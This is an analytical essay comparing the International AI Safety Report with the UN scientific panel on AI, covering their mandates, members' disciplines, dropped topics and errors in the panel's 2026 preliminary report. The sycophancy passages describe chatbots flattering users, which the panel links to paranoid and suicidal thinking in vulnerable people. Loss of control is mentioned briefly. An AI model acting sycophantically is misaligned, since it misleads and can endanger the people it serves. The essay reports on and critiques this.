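AI experts also agree less than climate experts do. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, some contributors to the first international AI safety report thought a slowdown in capability gains was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. *AI hysteria is out of control*, a 2023 opinion piece in Spiked, blamed experts for some of the most misleading claims about AI. On that view, a panel of them would not be impartial.

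An assessment can be useful when experts disagree, as long as it describes their disagreement accurately. The IPCC attaches a level of confidence to its findings and uses "likely" for outcomes with at least a 66 percent chance. In 1990 it put the eventual warming from doubled CO₂ at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. It gave the same range in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4 °C in 2021. The IPCC was useful to governments throughout. However, climate scientists disagreed mostly about how much warming to expect, while some AI researchers doubt that the dangers others fear are real. An AI panel might have to report two or three incompatible views for years, which would give legislators less to act on.

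Some of the alternatives to an IPCC-style panel would produce evidence instead of only reviewing it. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a body to evaluate models for such risks. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues called for a global AI observatory, which they said in Noema would have to work much faster than the IPCC and revise its findings more often. Either could supply the measurements that a review panel lacks.

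*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes giving the task to one of the largest machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS already has thousands of reviewers, a yearly schedule and AI companies' attention, so it could probably start sooner than a new international body. But nearly all of those reviewers are machine-learning researchers. They could settle what a model can do, while assessing its effects on wages or patients would again depend on people who don't attend the conference.

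## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

Two efforts now assess AI for governments, roughly as Pouget and colleagues proposed in 2024. The International AI Safety Report reviews research on the risks of general-purpose AI, such as chatbots that can do many kinds of tasks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI.

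According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, Britain announced the safety report at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Review evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to manage them | Review evidence on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
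| Selection | Britain chose the chair; countries and international bodies nominated advisers | Open call; the Secretary-General proposed a list and the General Assembly voted on it |
| Size | About 100 experts | 40 members, unpaid |
| Funding | British government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, with UN staff as secretariat |
| Review | Advisers, AI companies and civil society groups comment on drafts | Members read one another's drafts |
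| Schedule | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with short updates between them | Preliminary report in July 2026, first full report due in 2027, then one a year |
| Link to governments | Prepared for the international AI summits | Presented at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

Governments help choose the people in both bodies but do not approve what they write. The first safety report drew on experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. National nominees sit on an advisory panel, and Bengio and his writers decide what to do with its comments. The advisers are also expected to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The UN panel's findings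 need no UN review or approval, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

Governments do not approve the wording of the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel's reports. This makes both faster to produce than the IPCC's summaries, which member governments approve line by line, but also easier to ignore.

The UN panel reports to every UN member, while the safety report grew out of a summit with 30 invited countries. This difference matters to the many governments that have no say in how companies build AI. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance.

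### What the safety report stopped covering

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report had 13 sections on particular risks, and the February 2026 report has eight. The newer report kept but retitled the four sections on malicious use, which cover fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. It also kept the sections on unreliable systems and loss of control. Most of the changes were to the sections on social, economic and environmental risks.

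| Risk | Safety report, 2025 | Safety report, 2026 | UN preliminary report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | own section | own section | in the economics chapter |
| Bias | own section | no section | brief passages in several chapters |
| Gap between countries in AI research | own section | no section | two sections |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | own section | no section | own section, mostly on market and political power |
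| Environment | own section | no section | part of the security chapter |
| Privacy | own section | no section | part of the human rights chapter |
| Copyright | own section | no section | passing mentions |
| Human autonomy | no section | own section | part of the chapter on flourishing |

Bengio and his co-authors said that the 2026 edition would focus on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and would complement broader assessments, including the UN panel's. This narrower focus makes sense because a team that reviews fewer literatures in a year can review each one more carefully and avoid repeating other bodies' work.

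But the focus on frontier AI doesn't fully explain which topics the report covers. It kept the section on jobs and dropped the one on market concentration, even though markets are concentrated partly because the most advanced models cost so much to train. It also added a section on human autonomy, which discusses people who rely on AI for thinking or companionship, and they can do that with quite ordinary models.

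The 2025 International AI Safety Report's section on market concentration described a cross-field effect. If hospitals, banks and power companies all build on the same few models, a flaw in one model could disrupt all of them at once. The Safety Report has since dropped the subject. The UN panel has so far treated concentration mainly as a source of high prices, political power and dependence on foreign suppliers, and mentions reliability only in passing. As a result, simultaneous failure now receives little attention from either body.

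Roytburg and Miller wrote in late 2025 that official reports of this kind largely neglect bias and fairness. That was too harsh on the edition of the International AI Safety Report available at the time, which had a separate section on bias and covered race, gender, age and disability. It also covered privacy and unequal access to AI research, which ethics researchers care about. Roytburg and Miller's description fits the 2026 edition much better.

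The UN panel covers bias briefly. It discusses discrimination as a cause of inequality, as a breach of human rights, and as part of the reason AI works badly in most of the world's languages. Its security chapter also lists bias among the "alignment" risks, next to deception and loss of control, which puts the concerns of AI ethics and AI safety in one list. But the chapter claims, without giving an example, that alignment failures and security weaknesses make each other worse, and it leaves out the evidence that filters for toxic text have harmed marginalised groups.

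### Choosing the UN panel's members

The General Assembly set up the panel in resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution calls for a yearly summary of existing research, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It also lets the panel publish briefs on urgent subjects and form working groups, but excludes military uses of AI from the panel's work.

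An open call for panel members ran from late September to the end of October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The posts are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. The telecommunications agency ITU, the education and science agency UNESCO, and the UN office for digital technology reviewed the applications. Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, called this an independent review, but the digital office also coordinates the panel's secretariat. The members come from 37 countries, with no more than two from any one, and 19 are women.

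The Assembly then voted on the list as a whole. The Associated Press reported that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and said the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. The members' three-year term began on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

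The American objection is a stronger argument against UN regulation than against this panel, which can't set rules and makes no recommendations. But the Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue in the same resolution, and the panel reports to the Dialogue, where governments discuss policy. The United States also withheld its support from the 2026 safety report after backing the first one, as Bengio confirmed to TIME. Two American computer scientists still sit on the UN panel, in a personal capacity.

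### The members' disciplines

The table counts each member once, by main discipline, using the one-line biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The discipline is the field of the member's training or academic post if the biography gives one, and otherwise the field of their current work. For a joint post, it is the field named first. People who develop or study AI systems count under computing, even if they apply AI to medicine or farming.

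| Main discipline | Members |
|---|---|
| Computing and AI | 32 |
| Physics | 2 |
| Economics | 1 |
| Medicine | 1 |
| Philosophy | 1 |
| Journalism | 1 |
| Children's rights in digital settings | 1 |
| AI governance | 1 |

Some of these decisions are debatable. The economist, Leslie Teo, now manages AI products in Singapore, and the doctor, Bilal Mateen, is the chief AI officer of a health organisation. Classifying them by their current jobs would raise the computing count from 32 to 34. The biographies of three of the 32, Awa Bousso Dramé, Haitao Song and Jian Wang, describe work on AI or cloud computing but give no academic discipline. Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, has a doctorate in psychology. Leaving out all three would reduce the count to 29, still nearly three quarters of the panel.

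The count understates how much some members know about society. Hoda Heidari and Aleksandra Korolova, for example, are computer scientists who study AI's social effects, and Sonia Livingstone has spent much of her career studying how children use digital technology. But none of the biographies mentions psychiatry, labour economics or environmental science, which the panel has to assess.

According to the United Nations transcript, Ressa described the members at the report's launch as "physicists, doctors, economists, computer scientists", along with a philosopher and a journalist. By this count the panel has one doctor and one economist.

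Company ties are another possible source of bias. Four members work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and a fifth is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank. Members must disclose their interests and promise not to take instructions from anyone. The panel still criticised the industry, arguing in its report that without independent testing, assurance of an AI system's safety depends largely on the goodwill of its developer. Excluding company employees would remove some of the people who best understand the newest models.

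### Seven working groups and one chain of effects

Ressa told the General Assembly in June 2026 that the panel had organised its report around the questions the world is asking rather than academic convention. The members worked in seven groups, each covering one area. Bengio explained the procedure at the same briefing, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members ranked the groups and chose the one where they thought they could contribute most. To keep the groups from becoming isolated, they agreed that everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule. The whole panel met weekly, as did an editorial team with at least one person from each group.

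The arrangement resembles the IPCC's three groups, but with much more contact between them during the writing. Sycophancy is a good test of whether that contact worked, because it involves at least three of the panel's areas. It comes from how companies train chatbots, it harms patients, and the remedy depends on tests and rules. The table lists all seven areas and what each chapter contributes to the subject.

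| Area | Treatment of sycophancy |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | None |
| Societal applications: science, health, education and agriculture | None, though it warns against accidental medical use of general chatbots |
| Economic implications | None |
| Security, systems and environmental implications | Lists it as an alignment risk |
| Human rights, information and democracy | None, though it covers persuasion and manipulation |
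| Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Warns that it can encourage paranoid thinking and suicidal ideation |
| Management, governance and reliability | None, though it wants tests to cover users as well as models |

The panel therefore splits the causal chain across its seven chapters. The security chapter covers the cause and the chapter on flourishing covers the patients, but neither covers both. The governance chapter describes the kind of test that might catch the problem without mentioning the problem itself.

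The panel does connect the findings in the overview of the main evidence that precedes the chapters. One paragraph explains that people prefer answers that agree with them, that chatbots have therefore become sycophantic, and that sycophancy can encourage paranoid and suicidal thinking in vulnerable users. Researchers took about two years to connect the two literatures that these few lines cover. The panel also calls for legal incentives to make systems safer and for better tests of long conversations.

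The overview is less careful about causes. The panel writes that chatbots developed sycophancy to prolong conversations and create emotional attachment. The preference studies show that people reward agreement, which can produce sycophancy even if nobody wants longer conversations. In the executive summary, the panel writes that sycophancy has been linked to documented deaths. The deaths are real, but the panel's evidence for the link is mostly unproven allegations in lawsuits. In the case it describes at length, the chatbot stayed in a romantic role instead of directing a distressed teenager to help. A clinician might well call that a failure to respond to a crisis, which is a different fault from sycophancy.

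Psychiatrists on the panel or among its reviewers would probably have questioned the wording. The flourishing chapter's sentence about "AI psychosis" is more cautious. It says only that the term has entered the discussion, and cites one of the psychiatric papers that make no causal claim.

### Lost tax revenue and lost skills

The panel follows other chains of effects less far. If AI replaces workers, governments that rely on taxing wages could lose revenue, leaving less money for hospitals and schools. The overview says that a shift from labour to capital "may also raise fiscal concerns", and the economics chapter lists the effect on tax systems as a question for further study. Neither estimates the size of the loss or mentions the services that the taxes pay for.

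A rough estimate would not have been difficult. Suppose workers' share of a country's output fell from 60 percent to 45 percent, the median forecast of surveyed economists under rapid AI progress, while output stayed the same. Total pay would fall by a quarter, and so would the revenue from a flat tax on it. If that tax supplied half of the government's income, the government would lose an eighth of its budget unless it collected more from profits. AI might also raise output, which could offset some or all of the loss. Elsewhere in the overview, the panel explains that AI has brought measurable health benefits where clinics and follow-up care already existed. If lost revenue weakened those services, AI would help patients less, but the panel does not make this connection.

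Another chain of effects runs from schools to employers. The panel describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better during practice than students without one, but worse on a later test. A tutoring program that gave hints and step-by-step guidance raised practice scores by 127 percent and reduced the harm to later test results.

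The economics chapter discusses whether AI will cause workers to lose skills, and cites evidence that young Americans in occupations exposed to AI have lost jobs relative to others. It doesn't connect this with the experiment. The same people may learn less at school because a chatbot did their exercises and then look for junior jobs that a chatbot can do.

A preliminary report can't reasonably be expected to follow every chain of effects, and the panel acknowledges part of the problem by listing the path from individual use of AI to effects on society among its evidence gaps. Still, the difference between the overview and the chapters suggests that open meetings are not enough to get groups to write about one another's subjects. IPBES's nexus assessment avoided this by making the links between fields its subject. The UN panel could do something similar in one of its shorter briefs.

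### Evidence that comes too late

The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", a phrase it credits to the International AI Safety Report. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make them". The idea is close to Collingridge's dilemma.

To get evidence sooner, the panel proposes testing AI systems on practical tasks, with new tests to replace those that models have memorised or that have become too easy. It also proposes studying what happens inside models, though outsiders rarely have the access they need. It would also keep monitoring systems after release, through incident reports and anonymised data on how people use them. The panel notes that companies have no common standard for sharing usage data while protecting privacy.

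Monitoring would have helped most with chatbots and mental illness, because the harm appeared in private conversations after release. It would help less with open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them.

The FAQ calls the panel an "early-warning system", but its mandate is to review existing research. It can therefore give an early warning only when the evidence has been published but nobody has combined it, as in Swanson's fish oil case. It could do that well if its members read widely. If nobody has studied the effect, the panel can only list a gap in the research.

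The UN scientific panel on AI concludes that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. It also considers itself barred from studying chemical and biological misuse that concerns the military, so the same research could fall inside or outside its mandate depending on who might use the weapon.

A government warned that evidence may come too late still has to decide what to do in the meantime. Acting early could block a useful product over a danger that never appears, while waiting could allow irreversible harm. Which mistake is worse depends partly on values. The panel leaves the choice to governments, as its mandate requires, but it could say more about which AI decisions are easy to reverse.

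### Speed

The panel first met on 3 March 2026, held a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, and published its report on 1 July. Ressa said at the launch that the members wrote it in about a month and a half. It has 58 pages, compared with nearly 300 in the first safety report. In describing how it worked, the panel mentions more than 60 online meetings but no outside review of the draft. The members presented the report as a basis for wider consultation.

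Some of the errors look hasty. The executive summary says that more than 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the economics chapter, which cites the source, says that roughly 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The governance chapter refers readers to the section on market concentration for a discussion of how to test AI systems, but that discussion is in the previous section.

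A mistake in the economics chapter matters more. Citing a survey that matches the one by Karger and colleagues, the panel gives the median forecast for AI's contribution to total factor productivity as about 1.2 percent a year by 2030. But its footnote describes the 1.2 percent as total factor productivity growth, which includes growth from every source, even growth that would have happened without AI.

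The two readings lead to very different conclusions. An AI contribution of 1.2 percent a year would add up to almost 13 percent over a decade, about nineteen times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent. The chapter gives a conservative estimate of under 1 percent over ten years just before it cites the survey, so readers would naturally compare the two. An economist reviewing the chapter would probably have noticed, and the panel had only one economist.

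Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel chose to write a preliminary report because there was too little time for a comprehensive one. That is a fair reply to complaints about gaps, but less so to complaints about errors, since a shorter report is easier to check. Governments did benefit from having the report in time for the meeting it was written for, the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

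### Political balance and consensus

The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, was worried about the panel's independence from the start. Ressa told the Assembly that Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc, had asked whether science could stay independent of both politics and the industry that builds AI. She acknowledged that bringing 40 experts together does not remove the influence of governments and industry money. The bloc's representative, speaking for Uruguay at the same meeting, welcomed the panel as impartial.

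The panel includes people from China, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, but Ressa said that differences between nations were not the hardest part. The members agreed on the great majority of issues. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who have to agree will move towards the centre.

Not every chapter is limited to the minimum on which scientists agree. The chapter on AI science lists possible long-term developments, including self-improving AI agents and exponential acceleration of the technology, but it gives no probabilities for them and does not mention researchers who expect progress to slow. The 2026 safety report, by contrast, considers the possibilities that progress slows, continues or speeds up by 2030.

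The panel's mandate includes recording disagreements as well as consensus. The panel does this best in economics, where it sets out widely differing forecasts, and in its account of whether AI changed the outcome of elections. It does this least on loss of control, where researchers disagree a great deal about how likely the danger is. The panel could state its level of confidence in each finding, as the IPCC does, so that readers could tell well-tested findings from informed guesses.

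Journalists at the launch pressed the co-chairs about the lack of recommendations. One asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and make it harder to provide scientific evidence. Ressa added that the restriction makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Their argument is partly convincing, but the Office of Technology Assessment had a similar policy on recommendations and Congress still closed it. A panel can also lose its reputation for neutrality through the way it describes risks, even if it recommends nothing.

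### Overlap between the two bodies

*Putting humans at the centre*, a UN News article (Lennon and Mohamed, 2026), calls the UN panel the first global body of its kind. A UN press release (United Nations, 2026) describes the panel's preliminary report as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. By then Bengio's team had published two full safety reports, with help from experts nominated by about 30 governments. The claim to be first is reasonable only if "global" means that every UN member had a part in creating the body, or if the opportunities matter as much as the risks.

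In response to the charge of duplication, the UN panel's FAQ states that the panel fills a gap left by existing bodies because it is permanent and gives developing countries a voice. The second reason is stronger, since the safety report now has two annual editions and short updates, which make it continuous in practice too. However, the safety report depends on one government's support. The panel's preliminary report also covers farming, languages and school education, which the safety report mostly does not.

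The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the safety report at least seven times, including for claims that current forms of governance are fragmented and insufficient. The two groups share a chair and sometimes a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem to readers who assume they reached the same conclusion separately. Economic forecasts that reuse one figure from computer vision have the same problem. The panel would do better to cite the original studies, which would also make its claims easier to check.

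Bengio's double role also has advantages, because he knows what the safety report covers and can keep the UN panel from repeating it. The 2026 edition's narrower scope is a sensible division of work if the UN panel takes up the subjects the report dropped. Someone would need to compare the two contents lists every year to find subjects missing from both, but neither body has that job.

### Plans for 2027

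The panel plans to publish short thematic briefs before its next annual report. It lists child safety, the effectiveness of governance measures and AI's effect on the environment as likely subjects, and AI in law, finance, space and quantum technology as possible ones. Child safety would suit a cross-field brief, since it involves chatbot design, psychology, education and criminal law. The panel could add to its plans if member states set it new tasks through the Global Dialogue.

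The next annual report will inform the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts, which would help with the shortage of economists and doctors. He said another in-person meeting would be vital, because the one in Madrid had settled the report's structure, and he asked the governments present to keep paying for such meetings.
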